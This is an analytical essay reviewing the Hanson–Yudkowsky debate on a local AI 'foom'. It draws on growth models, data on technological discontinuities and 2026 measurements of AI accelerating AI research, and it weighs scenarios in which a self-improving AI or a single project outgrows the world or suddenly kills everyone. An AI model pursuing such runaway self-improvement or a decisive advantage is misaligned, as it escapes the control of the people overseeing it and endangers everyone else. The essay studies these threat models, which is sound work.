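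The same account treats Christiano as continuing Hanson's side of the debate. Both men expected many firms to take part and judged a takeoff by its effect on economic growth. But Christiano expected a continuous acceleration, while Hanson wrote in 2008 that he would "look more for sudden jumps" in the growth rate, since history had contained three. If the world economy went from doubling every fifteen years to doubling every month within two years, there would be no time for a four-year doubling in between. Hanson's forecast could therefore fail Christiano's test even if every country shared in the growth.

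Yudkowsky replied in an online chat debate in September 2021. He expected world output to keep growing by about 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He agreed that weaker AIs would come first but thought they would have much less effect. An hour before Fermi's nuclear pile became critical, it was almost critical but useless as a source of power. Yudkowsky argued that an invention can contain 95 percent of the ideas behind its successor without having even 10 percent of the impact. His example was Bitcoin, since he knew of no earlier currency that had all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

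The most famous case of this kind is the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano argued that usefulness should rise more steadily in AI, because companies try to make every version useful, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. Yudkowsky disagreed, because natural selection had made only modest changes to an ape's brain and the result could build nuclear reactors. He concluded that some small design changes must bring very large gains in general ability, whatever the designer is aiming at.

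He also doubted that useful AI would show up in economic output. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and testing and regulation caused the rest of the delay, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. This is a good objection to the test, because AI could spread widely and improve greatly before output doubled in four years. It is a weaker objection to the idea that rivals will be close behind, since regulators slow product sales more than AI research.

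Yudkowsky's examples show that a small improvement can have a sudden, large effect, but not who will benefit. If five projects reach the same threshold a week apart, the first has a lead of one week. Whether that lead is decisive depends on how long the takeoff lasts, which is Bostrom's question.

### Research without a single researcher

Eric Drexler, whose proposal of separate AI services Hanson had defended, questioned a different part of the foom scenario, the assumption that whatever improves itself must be one agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he called these services together "comprehensive AI services" and applied the idea to AI research, which involves many jobs, including proposing designs, gathering data, training systems, testing them and comparing the results. Drexler expected separate services to take over these jobs one at a time. Each would receive a task with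 a limited budget and deadline, deliver its result and stop. AI would then speed up AI research, as Yudkowsky expected, but no system would be rewriting itself or keeping the gains.

Yudkowsky had objected to this kind of view in 2008. He compared a human skill to the final product of an economy inside the brain. An economy that can make toasters can also make dishwashers and light bulbs. Similarly, a system that does biology research as well as a person must be able to form hypotheses and plan over long periods, and it could then learn many other jobs. Hanson answered such objections with his comparison to firms, which seldom gain by making everything themselves.

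Neither answer settles who would own the services. A thousand narrow systems in one company's data centre could produce as local a takeoff as a single mind could, if the company kept the improved versions to itself. Ownership depends partly on what the research loop needs. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* compares three kinds of loop. When AIs improve only software, power goes to whoever controls the algorithms and the existing computers. If they also need better chips, firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain too. If they need new factories and power plants as well, so do countries with large industries.

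### Outgrowing the world without a jump

These suppliers bring the argument back to Hanson's case from trade. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, takes up that case directly. Davidson supposes that AI and robots can do all work, so that a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Growth then gets faster as the economy gets bigger. In his simplest model, a country that starts with output Y0 has, after time t, an output of:

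Y = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

The formula describes an economy whose growth rate is its size times a constant, k, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40, with no trade or copying between them. If k is 0.001 and t is in years, they begin by growing at 6 and 4 percent a year.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Leader's share | Share if both grew exponentially at the same rate |
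|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| 8 | 115 | 59 | 66% | 60% |
| 12 | 214 | 77 | 74% | 60% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% | 60% |

Both economies follow the same formula, and neither makes a discovery that the other lacks. The leader wins because it started larger. Growth is also smooth. The two economies' combined output doubles between years 10 and 14, before it first doubles within a single year, which meets Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. So smooth growth can end with one winner, and Hanson's sudden change of growth mode could leave many. How abruptly AI improves and how widely its gains spread therefore need separate evidence.

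A country or bloc that cuts itself off from trade needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world, because the others can still trade among themselves. The United States produces about a quarter, so if it cut itself off, the other three quarters could outgrow it. Davidson thinks the United States could pass the halfway mark. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

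Hanson had stressed that no country makes everything it needs, but Davidson thinks a leader might accept the loss of trade. If ending trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what remained, and an economy that doubled every year would make up the loss in about nineteen months. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. Hanson's point about dependence is strongest when growth is slow, because rebuilding a lost supply chain then takes decades.

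Davidson finds diffusion a much more serious obstacle. The leader has to discover each technology, while followers can copy it, which is how Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States for long periods. Rivals can train their models on the answers of any AI they can pay to use, and they can take apart any robot they can buy. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American AIs would earn the most by telling workers in Germany, for example, how to build better robots in German factories, but those robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales, which would lower the country's output to raise its share of the world's output.

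Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely case is an alliance led by the United States that extends its existing chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try. His model leaves out military action, though a country that saw itself being outgrown would have a strong motive to intervene.

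Davidson thinks it is plausible but unlikely that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, which is the scenario closest to the one Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that helped its rivals. But it would also need factories, machines and robots, and the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such physical capital. If the company began with $1 trillion, it would need nine doublings to pass that total, which would bring it to $512 trillion. If a competitor would catch up in nine months, the company's capital would have to double every month.

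Davidson expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work, so the nine doublings would take about nine years. He later thought the company's chances were better, because by then a burst of software improvement might have taken its AI well past human level. A doubling every month is within the range Hanson forecast for the next growth mode, but in his forecast the whole world grows at that pace, so a company that starts with a four-hundredth of the world's capital would never catch up.

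## What the record of technology and of AI since 2008 shows

Either a smooth or an abrupt takeoff can end with one winner or many, so a history of sudden progress addresses only half of the dispute. The largest such history comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. It looked for discontinuities, or jumps in a technology's performance far above the earlier trend.

### Jumps in past technologies

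Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on 37 technological trends. Ten events each advanced some measure by more than a century of progress on the earlier trend, and this result held up when the researchers varied their method. Another five reliable jumps each equaled between ten and a hundred years of progress. AI Impacts (2015) also listed 53 smaller or less certain events.

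To measure a jump, the researchers compare a new record with what the earlier trend predicted for that date, and convert the excess into years of progress at the old rate. If the longest bridge span had been growing by 5 metres a year and a new bridge beat the prediction by 600 metres, the jump would be 120 years. Measuring in years lets them compare bridges with explosives, but it also makes a modest advance look huge if there had been little progress before it.

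The first nuclear weapons are among the ten because they released over a thousand times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives. The ten also include the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship so large when it launched in 1858 that no one built a larger ship for about forty years.

Ten large jumps in 37 trends is not a reliable base rate, because the trends are far from a random sample. AI Impacts (2019) started from around ninety suggestions of possibly abrupt changes, many of them answers to questions it had asked on Facebook and Quora. People naturally suggest inventions they remember as sudden. AI Impacts then dropped the weaker candidates before collecting data.

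The LessWrong post *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to correct for this. It judges that 12 of 50 technologies made a big jump, and assumes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That leaves 4 in 50, or 8 percent, which the post says might still be too high.

Eight percent is enough to show that large jumps happen, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. But a jump in one measure is much less than one party overtaking the world. The *Great Eastern*, for example, kept its record for decades but lost money for its owners. AI Impacts had wanted to know about jumps in the share of global wealth that a single entity owns, and none of the ten jumps is of that kind.

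We can combine the two steps in a rough illustration. After ten jumps without a takeover, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next jump leads to one. Multiplying this by 8 percent gives about 0.7 percent, close to Hanson's original figure. But the calculation treats AI as an ordinary technology, and Yudkowsky's whole argument is that it isn't one.

### How the 2008 predictions turned out

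The debate itself contains predictions about AI that we can now check. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post, takes predictions from the collected debate posts and scores each by whose followers would have been more surprised by the fifteen years after the debate.

Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to type a vast database of facts into a computer by hand. Hanson admired Cyc and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge, but modern AI systems have not needed it. Yudkowsky had proposed replacing every English word in the database with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. A chess program would play just as well after such a change, but he thought Cyc could do only a little counting and logic.

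Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive before brain emulations, while Hanson thought emulations were slightly more likely to come first. AI is far ahead, but the reviewer gave Yudkowsky only a little credit because both men had been very unsure about dates.

Hanson did better on the questions that matter most for locality. He had predicted that AI designs would converge as the industry matured, and by 2023 most leading systems used the transformer, a type of neural network. Developers could also adapt a network trained on one set of data to other tasks. Some readers disputed this verdict, because companies usually train new models from scratch and cannot easily combine what two finished language models have learned.

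There is stronger evidence that better methods spread. A better transformer helps with speech, text and images, and it helps anyone who learns how to build it. Yudkowsky had expected one AI's improvements to be little use to another, though by 2011 he granted that chess programs had gained from shared techniques. However, people did nearly all of this sharing, often by publishing papers, so it is weaker evidence about a project that keeps its methods secret or an AI that rewrites itself.

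The reviewer also sided with Hanson on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2008 that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996. But AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, succeeded largely because its makers used graphics chips to train a much bigger network. The computing power used for training then doubled about every six months until 2020, a roughly 65,000-fold increase over eight years.

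A project that needs so much hardware has to buy it from other companies and can't easily stay hidden. Hanson had this dependence in mind, but the expense also shuts out most competitors. Yudkowsky later attributed the need for computing power to the limits of human researchers rather than to a basic fact about computer science. If he is right, an AI that is better at research might remove that need.

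### AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 and a different kind of AI

The reviewer thought neither man had clearly won on two further questions. One was how much an AI needs accumulated human knowledge. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to have argued that the need for such knowledge would prevent rapid gains. Against this, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that improved by discarding human knowledge of Go. He granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself, but pointed out that humans had still needed centuries to master it.

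Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for narrow tools making quick progress without such knowledge, and that AlphaGo Zero was a narrow tool. The reviewer added that DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II, which involves hidden information and is more like the real world than Go, needed human games to get started. GPT-4, a much more general system, learned from a large share of everything people have written.

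This supports Hanson's view of where AI gets its knowledge, but it is less clear what it implies about whether one project could outgrow the world. Public text is available to every project, so it helps those that are behind catch up. But developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero did. Other projects don't get what a model learns this way unless someone copies the model or trains another on its answers.

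The other unsettled question was whether a simple design could do many different things. Yudkowsky said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had turned out simpler and more general than even he had argued, and that Hanson would have expected developers to train separate systems for many fields. The reviewer found no clear statement in the debate of Yudkowsky predicting a simple, general design. Yudkowsky had said that a human-level AI would be able to learn many jobs, and that building one would take perhaps ten more insights, or even one or two. But an AI that depends on a few insights can still have a complicated design.

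If Yudkowsky is right about simple designs, one good idea can raise an AI's ability in many fields at once, as a foom requires. But a rival can also copy a simple design more easily than a mass of details.

Overall, the reviewer judged that Hanson had done a little better and that concepts economists had already tested had predicted more than those Yudkowsky had devised for AI. The score rests on few items, and they are not independent because the success of large neural networks decided most of them. It also covers only systems that could not yet do much AI research.

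In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a later kind of AI could still take off within a single project. The human brain can work out new sciences and technologies without anyone to imitate, and Byrnes thinks its abilities come from a fairly simple way of learning that researchers have yet to discover. He thinks language models work differently and will not reach superintelligence. Once someone finds the brain's method, he expects it to need far less computing power than today's models. It might also need very little further work to go from unimpressive to superhuman, so a small team could get there before anyone else noticed.

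If Byrnes is right, the record of language models is a poor guide, because the sharing and the giant data centres are features of a technology that will be replaced. His argument depends on language models falling short, and it has become harder to defend as they take over more AI research. Language models may also find the missing method themselves, in which case it would probably appear first inside a large company whose competitors have similar AI researchers working on the same problem.

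### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best measurement so far of AI's effect on its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR's staff examine internal data for eleven weeks and interview about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

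Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that either the method had understated Anthropic's earlier figures or Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other developers do.

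METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Doubling the rate of AI progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' own productivity, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. An AI's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the software uses that power. If the two contributed equally to progress in the past and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

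Better software in turn needs both researchers' labour, L, and computing power for experiments, C. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally:

rate of software progress ∝ √(L × C)

If C does not speed up, L must grow fourfold to double the rate and ninefold to triple it. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guessed that AI now multiplies research labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated their own gain at about twelve times.

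Ten times the labour produces only about twice the progress, and such sharply diminishing returns are a reason to doubt a foom. But the next model may raise labour again, and Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would be the high-return cognitive reinvestment that Yudkowsky predicted and Hanson doubted.

### Whether the leader is pulling away

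METR compared Anthropic with Anthropic's own past, so the result does not show whether the company is pulling ahead of its rivals. If one of two equal companies doubled its pace while the other kept its old pace, the faster one would be ahead after a year by a year of progress at the old rate.

Nothing like that gap appeared among public models in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the two roughly tied on Epoch's index. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first and Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon just behind. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra first on 206 tasks from commercially valuable fields.

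The rivals seem to have sped up too, or to have copied quickly, and either would fit Hanson's forecast better than Yudkowsky's. They also had little time to react. METR found it plausible in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If so, four months of help from such models had not produced a visible lead.

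An overall score can hide which model leads in software engineering, the field that matters most for self-improvement. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra was ahead overall on Epoch's tests but scored 164 in software engineering, against 167 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Kan and colleagues also thought GPT-6.2 Astra was weak at software engineering. These differences are small, but a company that wants AI to write better AI would rather be ahead in software engineering than in mathematics.

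Unreleased models are a larger gap in the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the company's pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only when METR added internal models. A private lead could therefore grow while public models stayed level. OpenAI and Google also have internal models, and nobody has published a comparison of all three companies' best systems.

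Google's case shows how quickly a judgement about who is ahead can change. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier AI lab. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October the lab's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, though two other models were ahead of both.

Decrypt reported that same month that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. If so, a company could catch up without a strong self-improvement loop. But in late November the lab's new head credited Gemini's recovery to recursive self-improvement, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). The October finding is stronger evidence about the earlier models, because Google based it on an internal capability index, while the November remark was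 an executive's explanation.

Followers with fewer resources are further behind. Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, performed about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. When progress is twice as fast as it used to be, a six-month lag equals a year of progress at the old pace.

Anthropic also tried to stop its methods from spreading. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Yudkowsky had expected a leader to keep its discoveries to itself. He had also expected one project's improvements to be of little use to another, but in that case Anthropic would have had no reason to hide its own.

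### The economic size of a leading company

Anthropic is still tiny compared with the world economy, however fast its models improve. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had taken in $17 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, it would take in $68 billion a year, less than 0.07 percent of annual world output, which is more than $100 trillion.

Even this comparison overstates Anthropic's size, because world output counts only value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Anthropic buys enormous amounts of computing. Fortune put its future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, at about $895 billion, or some thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Hanson had argued that a winner's suppliers would share in its gains, and these contracts commit Anthropic to paying its suppliers a great deal. The contracts may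 also reserve chips and data centres that rivals would otherwise have used.

Revenue can also understate what an AI is worth to its users. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that competition from open-source models holds prices below that value. Todd also found that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would pass $100 trillion in a little over three years. By the third quarter of 2026, growth had slowed to about 47 percent a quarter, and at that rate it would take almost five years.

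Neither rate could last that long unless customers became rich enough to pay, and they would become rich by using the AI. Growth through sales therefore tends to spread the gains. A company following Hanson's imaginary UberTool plan would stop selling its best systems and use them itself, so its revenue would be a poor measure of its power.
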